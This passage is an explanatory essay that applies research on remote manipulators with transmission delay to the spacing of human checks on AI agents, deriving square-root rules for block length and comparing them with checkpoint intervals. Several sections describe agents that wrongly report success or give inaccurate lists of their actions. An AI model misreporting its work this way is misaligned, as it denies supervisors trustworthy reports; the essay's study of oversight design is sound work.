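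The formulas differ for very easy tasks. In Hoffmann's formula, a delay adds no time to a task with an index of zero. But an operator who must confirm the result has to wait at least once, however easy the move. Sheridan and Ferrell's formula can include that wait because N can be any number the planner counts or estimates.

The two formulas also differ at very short delays. As D approaches zero, the additive formula still adds a reaction time for every wait, although an operator without a delay has no reason to stop. Over ten waits, the difference is two seconds. The additive formula therefore describes people who already use move-and-wait, whereas Hoffmann's can also describe people who correct their movements continuously with slightly late feedback.

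Hoffmann's results suggest that people switch strategies at a delay of about 0.7 seconds, though this figure is approximate because only one of his four delays was longer. It lies between the 0.2 seconds at which some of Ichihara and Miura's participants began to wait in the stitching task and the 1.5 seconds in Korte and colleagues' experiment. The threshold probably depends on the task and the device.

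Later tests mostly support the delay term. Hoffmann and Karri added delays of up to 2 seconds to a mouse, and the formula again accounted for 97 percent of the variation. That figure excludes trials without an added delay, so it is good evidence for how completion time rises once the delay is noticeable, but weaker evidence that one line fits trials both with and without an added delay.

The formula accounted for only 38 percent of the variation in an experiment by Friston and colleagues, who added at most 0.08 seconds of delay to a very fast mouse system. They concluded that it holds only when the delay is long enough for people to notice. Yamanaka and Stuerzlinger point out that an earlier experiment by Stuerzlinger found no loss of performance below about 0.06 seconds. These limits hardly matter for someone operating an arm on the Moon, but they show that a constant measured at very short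 delays may not apply to long ones.

### Paths with a delay

Drury's law, which researchers on computer interfaces call the steering law, is the counterpart of Fitts's law for movement along a path. The time to follow a path without leaving it is proportional to the path's length divided by its width. Unlike Fitts's law, it has no logarithm, because the person has to stay accurate the whole way. The number of waits in the path example, A × f / W, is also proportional to length divided by width.

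Scholcover and Gillan (2018) found that delay had a linear effect on the time people took to guide a simple remote robot through a complex tracking task. In *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time*, Hoffmann and Drury (2019) showed that Drury's law, modified slightly to include delay, predicts this linear effect for a robot on a straight path. They found evidence for it in all the cases they examined.

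The linear pattern held whether the control set the robot's position or its speed, and whether the delay came before or after the control action. An operator who waits for the result of a move must wait for the whole round trip, so it shouldn't matter which part is slow.

Their model grew out of an experiment by Drury with no transmission delay. As Yamanaka and Stuerzlinger describe it, people drew a line with a pen around a circular track on paper while the room light went on and off. They could not safely move the pen in the dark, so they stopped until the light came back. This resembles move-and-wait because a person moves while they have useful information and pauses until more arrives.

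Yamanaka and Stuerzlinger doubt that findings from experiments with blinking lights apply to delays. Drury's participants saw the pen's true position whenever the light was on, but an operator with a delayed picture never sees the arm's current position while it is moving. The objection is strongest for people who steer continuously. With move-and-wait, the arm stops before the operator decides on the next move, so the delayed picture shows its true position if nothing has drifted.

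The researchers ran online experiments to test how delay affects path-following, with participants using their own mice. The participants crossed a line, followed straight and circular paths, followed paths that narrowed, and followed a path to a target at its end. In all five experiments, models with a linear term for the delay predicted completion times better than models without one and accounted for more than 94 percent of the variation. Because the participants worked at home, the researchers could not control their screens, mice or distractions. The number of participants partly makes up for this, since the models predict a group's average times.

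All of these straight lines assume that people can take as long as they need, so they do not apply to moving targets.

### How to need fewer waits

An operator usually cannot shorten the delay but may be able to reduce the number of waits. More accurate moves do this in both kinds of task. Reducing the error from 20 percent to 10 percent cuts the number of waits from three to two in the positioning example and from twenty to ten in the path example.

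Operators can become more accurate with practice. Dix notes that people must learn how a device turns their movements into motion, and how inaccurate it is, before they can judge how far to aim. Well-designed controls also help. Besides a brake for the whole arm, Black suggested brakes for single directions of movement. An operator who had the peg at the right height could then lock the height while correcting its sideways position, which would avoid another wait to fix a height that had already been right. Black also expected a better view of depth to improve performance.

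Looser tolerances have the same effect as more accurate moves and may be easier for a task designer to achieve. On the path, doubling the tolerance from 2 millimetres to 4 halves the waits from ten to five and saves 16 seconds. In the positioning task with 10 percent error, the same change saves nothing, because the first move ends 20 millimetres from the mark and the operator still needs a second one. Only a tolerance of 20 millimetres would make one move enough. Before widening the clearances, a designer should therefore find out whether the task requires accuracy along the whole route or only at the end.

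Better prediction lets the operator do more between one actual image and the next. *Predictive displays* use a model of the machine to show immediately where the operator's commands should take it. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes these displays, and commands worked out in advance from the intended movement, as remedies for the lag between command and picture. It treats the instability of continuous control as a separate problem, for which it proposes a hand controller that pushes back against the operator to keep corrections slow enough for the delay. The controller may keep the arm from oscillating, but it doesn't show the operator where the arm is now.

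Prediction can reduce movement time even on an ordinary computer. Yamanaka and Stuerzlinger report that Wiese and Henze used neural networks to predict where a mouse pointer would be and drew it there early, making the delay effectively negative. People took 610 milliseconds to follow a straight path when the pointer was 50 milliseconds early, and 680 milliseconds when it was 50 milliseconds late.

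With a perfect predictive display, the lunar operator could follow the whole path on the predicted picture and wait once at the end to confirm the result. This would cut the waiting time in the example from 32 seconds to 3.2. A real model has errors that accumulate until the next true picture arrives, so the tolerance still limits how far the operator can safely go. If the display reduced the error from 10 percent of each move to 2 percent, the longest safe move would grow from 20 millimetres to 100, and the path would take two waits. The model would also have to include whatever the arm might touch. One of Black's students jammed the arm against the table, and a display whose model left out the table would have shown the arm moving freely.

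## What carries over from remote manipulators to AI agents, and what does not?

Accurate aim and a predictive display let an operator go further between waits, but every correction still has to come from Earth. Under supervisory control, the machine makes some of the corrections itself. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed it for work on the Moon and beyond. Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) presented the subject at a conference on artificial intelligence in *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*. In *Superman*, a report on a later MIT system, Brooks and Sheridan compare the human's role to that of anyone with subordinates. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine how to do it, monitors and corrects it, and trusts it with the rest.

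Sheridan and Ferrell's formula, T = T₀ + N × (R + D), shows why this should save time. Under direct control, N counts every movement whose result the operator has to see. If the machine can finish a subgoal by itself, such as grasping a block, N counts only the subgoals. With a delay (D) of 3 seconds and a reaction time (R) of 0.2 seconds, a task with 30 movements but only four subgoals would keep the operator waiting about 13 seconds instead of 96.

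### Early tests of supervisory control

McCandlish tested this idea in an early experiment with simulated fingers and did not find the expected saving. Two subjects put the block into the hole both by hand and with his three short programs. The table shows their averages.

| | D.B., by hand | D.B., with programs | K.C., by hand | K.C., with programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, 12.8-second delay | 30 | 21 | 24 | 16 |
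| Time, 12.8-second delay (seconds) | 210 | 207 | 230 | 286 |
| Time, no delay (seconds) | 90 | 140 | 91 | 129 |

Both subjects gave about a third fewer commands with the programs, but neither finished noticeably sooner. One reason is that the programs were slow, adding 40 to 50 seconds even without a delay. If all the extra time at the long delay was waiting, the formula gives a rough estimate of how often each subject waited. D.B. waited about nine times by hand and five times with the programs, but the slow programs used up the time he saved. K.C. waited about eleven times by hand and twelve times with the programs. McCandlish observed that operators still waited while the programs ran, and that they would have liked an occasional picture to confirm that the machine was doing the right thing.

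He had also told his subjects to use few commands and not to hurry, so the experiment tested effort better than speed. At the long delay, both subjects found the task much easier with the programs, and D.B. objected when he had to work without them again.

A few years later, Hill and Bliss found a large saving in time in *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*. The operator had to unscrew a nut from a bolt and drop it into a container, with a delay of 2.6 seconds. He first moved the arm to the container and to a test position a few centimetres behind the nut, and the computer stored both positions. He then grasped the nut and started the program. After each turn, the arm pulled the nut back toward the test position. If the arm could not reach that position, the nut was still attached, and the arm turned it again.

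With the delay, removing a nut with the program's help took less than a fifth as long as doing it by hand. The program's own part took equally long with and without the delay, because it needed no signals from the operator. The evidence is thin, since the only subject was apparently Hill himself and he did each condition twice. But the saving is too large to dismiss, and the task helps to explain it. Removing a nut by hand means repeatedly grasping, turning and letting go, with waits throughout. A single program replaced nearly all of this, whereas McCandlish's programs each replaced a short part of a short task.

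*Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, by Brooks and Sheridan, reports a more thorough experiment with no delay. It compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control on six tasks, including removing a nut, fetching a tool and digging. Supervisory control was generally faster than every manual method except one, in which the arm copied the operator's movements and passed forces back to his hand. That method was slightly faster but led to more errors. Brooks and Sheridan expected a delay to increase the advantage of supervisory control but had not yet tested this.

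They also noticed a new kind of error. In one task, the operator guided the arm to an object and pressed a button to choose which of two buckets the computer should put it in. Operators occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the arm delivered the object to the wrong bucket, exactly as instructed.

### Rehearsing the work first

Operators can also do the work on a simulation and send the commands afterwards. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, suggests that an operator could practise a manoeuvre on a computer model until satisfied, and only then send it to the real machine. *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay* (Paul, Lindsay and colleagues, 1993) describes a system in which the operator moves a simulated arm and can see and feel the simulated objects without delay. The computer turns his movements into simple commands, which the distant robot carries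 out a few seconds later.

If the robot meets something that the simulation did not predict, it stops and leaves the solution to the operator. The operator's display returns to the point where the robot got stuck, and he can feel a replay of the movements that led there before he continues. Paul and colleagues left out instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". They argued that nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong, and that each corrective action could also go wrong.

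### From manipulators to agents

AI agents already have much of the independence that these engineers were trying to give their machines. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that looks for improvements to ad-ranking models. It proposes ideas, plans experiments, runs them and analyses the results. After each stage, an engineer can let it continue, ask for changes or end the session.

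This is supervisory control with one check per subgoal. Gao and colleagues report that the system completed several times as many rounds of experiments per engineer-week as engineers working by hand. But they did not compare different spacings of the checks, so their result does not show that this spacing is best. The manipulator experiments involved no language models, so whether their lessons apply to agents depends on how similar the two situations are. The situations differ in five ways that affect how long a block should be.

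### A delay that people can shorten

The lunar operator could not shorten his delay, but an organisation can shorten an agent's wait for approval with better notifications, agreed times for answering or a second approver.

Queues make the difference larger. Suppose that several agents share one approver, who takes three minutes on average to answer a request, and that a new request arrives every four minutes on average. The approver is then busy 75 percent of the time. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely, queueing theory gives the average wait before the approver starts on a request:

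wait = time per request × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the approver is busy. Here the wait is nine minutes. A second approver working from the same queue would reduce it to about half a minute.

The step size also affects this delay, whereas it never affected the lunar one. If the blocks are twice as long, requests arrive about half as often. If each request now takes four minutes to answer, the approver is busy half the time and the wait falls from nine minutes to four. But if a block twice as long takes twice as long to check, the approver is as busy as before and the wait doubles from nine minutes to 18.

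On the whole, this difference argues for shorter blocks. An operator on Earth had to accept the delay and do as much as possible with each move, but a supervisor who finds the waits too long should first try to shorten them. Longer blocks make sense when nobody will be available for hours, if the work is safe to leave unsupervised.

### An agent can check some of its own work

During an open-loop move, neither Black's students nor the arm they controlled could detect an error. But an agent gets feedback after every action, so its block of actions is open loop only for the human. If the agent mistypes a file name, the computer returns an error message and the agent can correct the name a second later.

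Gao and colleagues' agent uses such feedback extensively. It edits a copy of the code, then runs automatic tests and a short trial before starting the full training run. If the run fails, the agent tries to work out whether the computer system or its own change was the cause. It can then retry or repair the run, up to a fixed limit. A human who checked each of these actions would mostly find errors that the agent was about to find anyway.

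This is a strong argument for longer blocks, but only where the agent's feedback is good. Gao and colleagues asked their agent simple questions about one model's settings, evaluation and equipment. With specialised tools and knowledge, it answered 68 percent correctly, compared with 16 percent for a general-purpose agent that had tools but lacked that knowledge. Even the better agent was wrong about its surroundings almost a third of the time on these questions.

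Some work gives an agent hardly any feedback. An agent can test a program it writes, but it gets no error message if the tone of a condolence letter is wrong. In such work, an agent partway through a block of actions is nearly as blind as an operator on Earth moving a manipulator on the Moon, so the human should check sooner.

The agent's feedback also covers only what someone thought to test. Hill and Bliss's program tested whether the arm could reach a position behind the bolt. If the jaws had slipped off the nut, the arm would still have reached that position and then opened its empty jaws over the container.

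### Judging a proposal or a result

Move-and-wait and advance approval catch different mistakes. After each wait, the lunar operator saw what his last move had done, whereas a human who approves an agent's action in advance sees only the proposed action.

Suppose an agent is tidying a list of 10,000 customers and proposes to merge all entries that have the same name and postcode. A supervisor who reads the proposal may remember that some customers are fathers and sons who share a name and live together, and can reject the rule before the agent applies it. But the proposal does not show that 3,000 entries have no postcode, or that the rule would merge every John Smith among them into one customer.

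A supervisor who reviews the result sees that the list has shrunk to 8,000 entries, when only a few hundred duplicates seemed likely, and realises something is wrong. But the supervisor might never notice that fathers and sons had been merged, because a merged entry looks like any other. By then, the old list can be restored only if someone kept a copy.

Approval argues for shorter blocks. The right tenth action often depends on what the first nine turn up, so the supervisor who approves ten actions at once is partly guessing. Review after the fact allows longer blocks as long as the agent can undo its work, because the result shows the combined effect of all the actions. (Actions that no one can undo need approval whatever the length of the block.)

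*State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Whitney, 1968) describes a way to make approving a long plan more reliable. The operator would name a goal, such as putting a wrench on a shelf, and a computer would work out a sequence of simple commands for him to approve. The computer's model contained the expected result of each command, and a smaller computer beside the arm would compare readings from the arm's touch sensors with those expectations as the work went on.

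Whitney could do this because he assumed a small, orderly site and a limited set of commands. An agent has no complete model of a company's files, but it can still say in advance what it expects. In the customer example, it could propose the rule with the expected result, "about 200 entries will disappear", and stop if the number was very different. Better still, it could rehearse the merge on a copy of the list, as Paul and colleagues' operators rehearsed in a simulation. The supervisor would then see the result before approving the change to the real list.

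### Mistakes that the next action does not correct

When the lunar operator missed the rock, he knew what he had been aiming for, and his next move usually brought the arm closer to it. An AI agent can make mistakes that its next actions do not reduce.

An AI agent may misunderstand the goal. If a user asks for a shorter report and the agent removes the evidence instead of the repetition, each further action moves the report further from what the user wanted. The agent's own checks will not reveal the mistake, because they confirm that the report is getting shorter. The operators who pressed the wrong button had the reverse problem, because they gave the machine the wrong goal and it carried that goal out correctly.

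An agent may also repeat one mistake throughout a block. Suppose it is converting the dates in 40 files and reads 3/4 as 3 April when the files mean 4 March. All 40 files will then be wrong. A supervisor who checks the first two will find the mistake before the agent converts the other 38. If the agent had instead made a random slip in only one file, the same check would have only a 5 percent chance of finding it. A short first block therefore guards well against a repeated mistake, and once the first few files are right, the agent can do the rest in a much longer block.

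The supervisor may not learn of either mistake if the agent wrongly reports success. Black's students saw the arm for themselves, though with a delay, whereas a supervisor who reads an agent's summary depends on the agent to decide what to mention. Supervisory control has always involved some of this risk. Brooks and Sheridan's *Superman* describes an arrangement in which the remote computer passes on only the information that seems necessary for supervision.

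A false report does more damage in the middle of a long block than at the end of a short one, because the agent keeps building on work it never finished. Shorter blocks limit that damage but do not make the report more accurate. To check the report, the supervisor needs evidence that does not depend on the agent's description, such as test output or the changed files.

These mistakes are all reasons to use shorter blocks, particularly at the start of a task, when the supervisor does not yet know whether the agent has understood it.

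### What the supervisor does while waiting

A lunar operator could do nothing useful during a three-second wait, but a supervisor whose agent works alone for twenty minutes can attend to something else, including other agents. Sheridan expected one person at one control station to be able to supervise many remote robots.

For the lunar operator, the time the task took and the time he spent on it were the same. For the supervisor of an agent, they are different:

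elapsed time = agent's working time + number of checks × (delay + time per check)

human time = number of checks × time per check

Suppose an agent does 80 minutes of work in four blocks, and a supervisor who always answers at once spends four minutes checking each block. The task takes 96 minutes, including 16 minutes of the supervisor's time. Now suppose the agent stops twice as often. Each check covers half as much work but still takes three minutes, because the supervisor has to recall what the task was about. The task now takes 104 minutes, 8 percent longer, while the supervisor's time rises by half, to 24 minutes.

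Someone in a hurry for one result would hardly notice the difference, but someone supervising five agents would need two hours instead of 80 minutes. This favors longer blocks when human time is the scarcer resource. Limited human time also restricts how many agents one person can supervise, because each additional agent makes the others wait longer for an answer.

People do not always use the time that automation frees. McCandlish's subjects could have let the programs run, but they waited and wanted to watch. A supervisor who does not trust an agent may likewise follow every action in a long block, which then saves no human time.

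### Ending a block at a subgoal

Two of these differences favour longer blocks of actions between approvals: an agent can test its own work, and its supervisor can do something else in the meantime. Three favour shorter blocks: it may be possible to shorten the delay, the supervisor can judge a proposal only to a limited extent, and the agent can make large, consistent mistakes. No single number of actions can satisfy all of these considerations, partly because the number of actions is a poor measure of what the agent has achieved.

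The nut in Hill and Bliss's task came off after five or six turns. A program that always stopped after five would sometimes have left the nut on the bolt, and the operator would have waited for a picture only to see unfinished work. Their program stopped when the nut appeared to be off, which was the result the operator wanted.

The same applies to an agent that has to replace an outdated component in a program with three parts. If it stops after every ten actions, the first stop may come when it has changed half of the first part and the program does not run. The supervisor sees a list of failed tests and cannot tell whether the agent has made a mistake or has not finished. If the agent instead stops when it has finished changing the first part, which may take seven actions or fourteen, the supervisor can judge the work by the tests, which should pass unless something is wrong.

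Ending a block at a subgoal that the supervisor can check is therefore better than ending it after a fixed number of actions. A suitable subgoal produces a result that would look different if the work had gone wrong, and it leaves nothing half done while the agent waits. The stages of Gao and colleagues' agent mostly fit this description. Gao and colleagues say that a check before training can catch code changes based on something the agent made up, and that a check before the final proposal can catch a faulty evaluation.

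Subgoals can also differ in size within one task. In the date example, the first subgoal could be two correctly converted files, and the second could be the remaining 38. A supervisor about to leave for the night could set a larger subgoal than one at their desk.

A limit on the number of actions is still useful as a backstop, because an agent that cannot reach its subgoal might otherwise keep trying indefinitely. Gao and colleagues similarly limit how often their agent may retry a failed run, to avoid wasting computing time. If the supervisor sets the limit well above the expected number of actions and the agent still reaches it, either the subgoal was harder than it looked or the agent has gone wrong, and in both cases a human should review the work.

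## How many actions should run between checks if errors cost only time?

In most tasks, an agent could stop for a check at any of several subgoals, some a few actions apart and some dozens. Choosing where to stop is simplest when the agent can undo and repeat everything it does, because mistakes then only waste time. The supervisor can estimate how long the task would take with each spacing of the checks and choose the quickest.

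### What a mistake costs

Zhou and colleagues built such an estimate from how their eight participants handled mistakes. They divide this into four stages: confirmation of the result, diagnosis to find the first mistake, correction and redo. The participants confirmed the result in all 40 runs, went on to diagnosis in 35 and corrected the agent in 33. Diagnosis took some care because the agent's list of its actions was often wrong. In one run, the list gave 4 July as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed the agent had selected 9 July.

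The estimate assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong. Real tasks are sometimes less clear, as when one agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. The estimate also assumes that users don't know the task well and so read the history from the beginning, although two experienced players of the video game Overcooked skipped to the key moments. It assumes that an error spoils every later action until someone corrects it. Finally, it assumes that everything before a point the user has confirmed is correct, which is true only if people notice the errors they look at.

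With these assumptions, Zhou and colleagues could write down the expected time for any choice of the next check. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to action i, and the next check comes after action j. Let V(i) be the shortest expected time from action i to the end of the task. Then

expected time = check + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnosis + correction + redo + V(m − 1)]

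The user spends time on the check whether or not it finds an error. If there is no error, the task continues from action j. Otherwise, the first error could be at any action m in the block, so the formula adds up the time for each possible m, weighted by its probability. The user inspects the actions from i + 1 to m and corrects the agent, which then redoes the actions from m to j. Only the actions before m count as confirmed, so the remaining time is V(m − 1). The formula leaves out the time the agent needs to carry out each action once, since that is the same for every schedule.

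A small example uses the timings from their simulation of image editing: 10 seconds for a check, 3 seconds to inspect an action during diagnosis and 10 seconds to redo one. The agent gets each action right 91 percent of the time. With one action left, the expected time T is

T = 10 + 0.09 × (3 + 10 + T)

which gives 12.3 seconds. T appears on both sides because the agent may get the action wrong again. With two actions left, checking after each takes 24.5 seconds on average, while checking both together takes 15.8, so a single check at the end is better. The calculation can then move back to three actions, using the answers for one and two, and so on to the start of the task. This method of solving a problem backwards and storing the answers is called *dynamic programming*.

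Like Zhou and colleagues' program, the example leaves out the time it takes to tell the agent how to correct its mistake. Every error needs a correction wherever the checks are, so this time doesn't affect where the checks should go.

The program can use a different success rate for each action. In one simulation of a 16-action task, the success rate was 90 percent for the early actions, 75 percent for four actions in the middle, and 95 percent for the rest. The program put checks closer together in the unreliable middle part. When later checks took longer than earlier ones, it spaced the later checks further apart.

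### A trial with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the calculated checks with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent on three kinds of task. The simulation kept the agent's speed and errors the same, so only the timing of the checks differed.

| | Shopping | Image editing | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the task | 8 | 12 | 16 |
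| Assumed success per action | 87.5% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to redo an action (seconds) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Time saved by the calculated checks | 17.4% | 7.5% | 15.6% |

On average, a task took 229 seconds with the calculated checks and 265 seconds with only a check at the end, a saving of 13.54 percent. Participants spent more time on checks but less on diagnosis and redoing work. Each check took 38 percent less time because there were fewer actions to consider.

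The saving was about 29 percent when the error came early in the task and about 2 percent when it came in the middle. When the error came late and left little to repeat, the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent longer.

The average saving applies to tasks in which something goes wrong, because the researchers planted an error at the same place in both runs of each comparison. At the success rates in the table, about a third of real tasks would contain no error, and the extra checks would only slow those down. Some would contain two or more errors, and the checks might save more time on those. The trial therefore doesn't measure the average saving over a normal mixture of tasks.

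It also leaves out the long waits when a supervisor is busy elsewhere. Participants watched a screen that showed the agent was working, and they could answer as soon as it stopped. The agent's work took up about 78 percent of the total time.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the extra checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Participants wanted more checks on tasks they considered important or difficult and fewer on trivial ones. Many considered shopping trivial even though agents often fail at it, so a user's impression of a task's difficulty is a poor guide to the agent's error rate.

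No group in the trial checked every action, but Zhou and colleagues also simulated different checking frequencies. Each simulated action had a fixed chance of being followed by a check, which they varied from very low to nearly certain, averaging 5,000 runs for each setting. In all three kinds of task, the time was long with very few checks, fell as checks became more frequent, and then rose again. Their calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. So when all actions are about equally reliable, the number of checks matters much more than their exact positions.

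### A simple rule for the step size

Since exact positions matter so little, a supervisor can use a simpler calculation that gives only k, the number of actions in a block. The calculation is approximate and assumes a long task split into equal blocks. Let c be the time each check takes, including any wait for the human, and q the chance that an action is wrong. Let r be the time to redo an action and d the time to inspect one during diagnosis.

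One check for every k actions adds c/k to the time per action. An error falls, on average, about halfway through a block. The user then inspects about k/2 actions to find it, and the agent redoes about k/2 actions, so each error costs k(r + d)/2. Since a fraction q of actions are wrong, the extra time per action is

c/k + qk(r + d)/2

The first term shrinks as blocks get longer and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best step size:

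k* = √(2c / (q(r + d)))

In the image-editing simulation, c is 10 seconds, q is 0.09, r is 10 seconds and d is 3 seconds, so the best step size is about 4. The table shows the extra seconds per action for other step sizes. The last column uses the full equation for a long task with equal blocks, again excluding correction time.

| Actions per block | Checks | Rework | Total by the simple rule | Total by the full equation |
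|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 13.5 |

The simple rule underestimates the total because the agent can get a redone action wrong, which means another check. The first error in a block also tends to come before the middle, which leaves more to redo. But both calculations give four as the best step size.

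The supervisor doesn't need to get the block length exactly right. By the simple rule, blocks twice or half the best length add only 25 percent to the extra time, and blocks three times the best length add 67 percent. Because the rule takes a square root, an estimate of the error rate q that is wrong by a factor of four makes the block length wrong by only a factor of two.

A more reliable agent can work in longer blocks. If it gets one action in a thousand wrong and the timings stay the same, the best step size rises from 4 to about 39. A 90-fold drop in the error rate therefore makes the blocks only about nine times longer.

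A long wait has a similar effect. If the same reliable agent waits ten minutes for each answer, c rises to 610 seconds and the best step size to about 306. Blocks of 39 would add about 16 seconds to each action, compared with 4 seconds for blocks of 306. A longer delay justifies longer blocks here because mistakes only waste time, unlike on the operator's path, where the tolerance is fixed.

The rule becomes unreliable when a block is likely to contain an error, so it should be used only when qk is well below one. Suppose the agent that gets 9 percent of its actions wrong also has to wait ten minutes at each check. The rule gives blocks of 32 actions, which would contain almost three errors on average. The full equation gives blocks of about 23 actions, but only about one in nine of those would be free of errors, and each completed action would take almost a minute and a half of extra time.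 The supervisor would gain far more by answering sooner or using a better agent than by changing the number of actions per block.

### Time to read and time to start reading

A check usually takes longer when there is more to read. Suppose it takes a fixed time c₀, in which the user stops other work and recalls the task, plus a reading time of a seconds per action. With k actions between checks, the checks add c₀/k + a to the time per action. Since a is the same for every k, it doesn't affect which k is best, and the rule for choosing k should use only c₀ as the checking time.

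This casts some doubt on the simulated comparison with checking every action. Zhou and colleagues used the same checking time for every block length, 10 seconds in the image-editing case, even though a user could inspect a single action during diagnosis in 3 seconds. If a check of four actions consists of 2 fixed seconds plus 2 seconds of reading per action, the best block length drops from 4 actions to about 2. Checking every action would then add 4.6 seconds per action, only slightly more than the 4.2 seconds for blocks of two.

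The fixed part may be small for someone who is already watching the screen, as the participants were. It is probably much larger for someone who has to leave other work. Checking every action is slow according to the timings in the model, but nobody in the trial worked that way, so this result still needs a test with people.

The supervisor also has to decide whose time to count. If the goal is to finish as soon as possible, c includes the wait and r includes the agent's time to redo its work. If the goal is to use the least human time, and the supervisor can do something else meanwhile, neither the wait nor the agent's time counts, and the rule becomes √(2c₀ / (qd)). With 10 fixed seconds per check, 3 seconds to inspect an action and one error in a thousand actions, this gives blocks of about 82 actions, whether the wait is ten seconds or ten minutes.

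### Saving a computer's work

The square-root rule is much older than AI agents. In 1974, a program that ran for hours on a large computer had to start again from the beginning if the machine failed, unless it had saved its state along the way. Such a save is called a *checkpoint*. Saving too often wasted time and saving too rarely meant repeating a lot of work, but according to Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, people chose the interval by rules of thumb with little justification. He derived a formula:

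best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

He applied it to an IBM computer he knew. It ran for about 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

For an agent, the check takes the place of the save, and 1/q is the average number of actions between errors. Young assumed that people notice a failure almost at once, so the computer loses the work it did between the last save and the failure. An agent's error goes unnoticed until the next check, so the agent instead loses the work it did after the error. On average, both lose about half an interval's work.

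Young also assumed that failures come at random, though he admitted that in practice they cluster, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". The same can happen when a user's correction doesn't remove an agent's misunderstanding. Young treated the best interval as a target that people could not always meet exactly, because programs often saved only at the end of a step and steps varied in length. A supervisor can treat k* the same way and choose subgoals whose number of actions is closest to it.

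*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) examined when Young's formula works. The formula assumes that a failure wastes half an interval, which is accurate only if the interval is much shorter than the time between failures. When failures are more frequent, the first one tends to come early in the interval. A computer then loses less work, because it has done little since the last save, but an agent loses more, because it takes more actions after the error.

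Daly tested his fuller formula on a simulated computer that took 5 minutes to save. With 24 hours between failures, his formula gives an interval of 117 minutes between saves, and Young's gives 120. With 15 minutes between failures, the intervals are 9 and 12 minutes. In that case, the simpler model's predictions of total running time failed completely, while the fuller model's still matched the simulation.

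Daly also found that the time needed to restart the computer has no effect on the best interval. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives a square-root rule for how often to save a large language model during training, and the fixed time needed to recover from each failure doesn't affect that interval either. For the same reason, the time needed to correct an agent has no effect on the best placement of checks in Zhou and colleagues' program, because moving the checks doesn't change how many corrections the agent needs.

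Model training also gives a practical example of how little a moderate error in the interval matters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 processors with about 56 hours between failures. For part of the run, the interval between saves was about three times the optimum, and failures alone took up 2 to 3 percent of the time. Later, with an interval of 81.5 minutes, saving and failures together took up 1.82 percent, compared with 1.72 percent at the calculated optimum.

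### When a program does the checking

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, apply this kind of rule to AI agents, but a program checks the work instead of a person. If a block contains an error, the agent goes back to the last accepted point and repeats the whole block. When errors are rare and checks are cheap enough, the best step size is approximately

k* = √(c / q)

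where c is the cost of a check measured in agent actions. The 2 is missing because a failed block costs all of its actions, whereas a user who finds the error can keep the actions before it.

A human supervisor has the same choice between finding the error and having the whole block redone. On average, finding the error takes k(r + d)/2 and redoing the block takes kr, so diagnosis saves time when inspecting an action is quicker than redoing it. In the image-editing example, inspection takes 3 seconds and a redo takes 10, so diagnosis is faster. Retrying without a diagnosis is also unlikely to fix a misunderstanding, because the agent would probably make the same mistake again.

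Zhao and colleagues tested their full formula with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations in which each result fed into the next. The model got about 4.9 percent of the steps wrong. A program checked each block of steps perfectly, and each check counted as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The formula predicted best block sizes of 4, 8 and 16 steps, and the measured totals were lowest at those sizes. On 100 new chains, their rule set a check after every four steps, and the measured total matched the forecast of 25.2 model calls per chain.

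This is good evidence that the rule works when its assumptions hold, but the task was arithmetic and the checker never made a mistake. Error rates also varied sharply between points in the chains, so a single rate did not fully describe them. Zhao and colleagues show that if the chance of an error always stays between two limits, the expected cost stays between the expected costs at those limits. A supervisor who knows only a range for q can therefore calculate a range for the expected cost.

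They also consider checks that take longer for longer blocks. If a check has no fixed time, the best block length is one action. If it takes a fixed time plus an amount that grows with the block, the square-root rule still holds, but the best blocks are slightly shorter than the fixed time alone would suggest. In their model, every failed block must be redone and read again, so reading time does not cancel out completely.

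Their most useful result for a human supervisor is that a quick check after every step can make thorough checks necessary much less often. In a calculated example, an agent gets 5 percent of its steps wrong, and a thorough check takes as long as two steps. With thorough checks alone, the best interval is about five steps, and each completed step takes as long, on average, as 1.81 unchecked steps. The example then adds an automatic test after every step. The test takes a fifth as long as a step, misses 1 percent of wrong steps and rejects 5 percent of correct ones, and the agent repeats any rejected step. With this test, the thorough check is needed only every 51 steps, and the average time per completed step falls from 1.81 to 1.41 unchecked steps.

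If a human does the thorough check, automatic tests could thus cut interruptions by about nine-tenths. The number of actions between human checks should then depend mainly on the rate of errors that the tests miss. But the example assumes that the tests miss errors at random, whereas real tests may miss the same kind of error every time.

### How reliable are current agents?

The agents that Zhou and colleagues had in mind finished only about 30 percent of long tasks. Newer agents are much more reliable. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives each model a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

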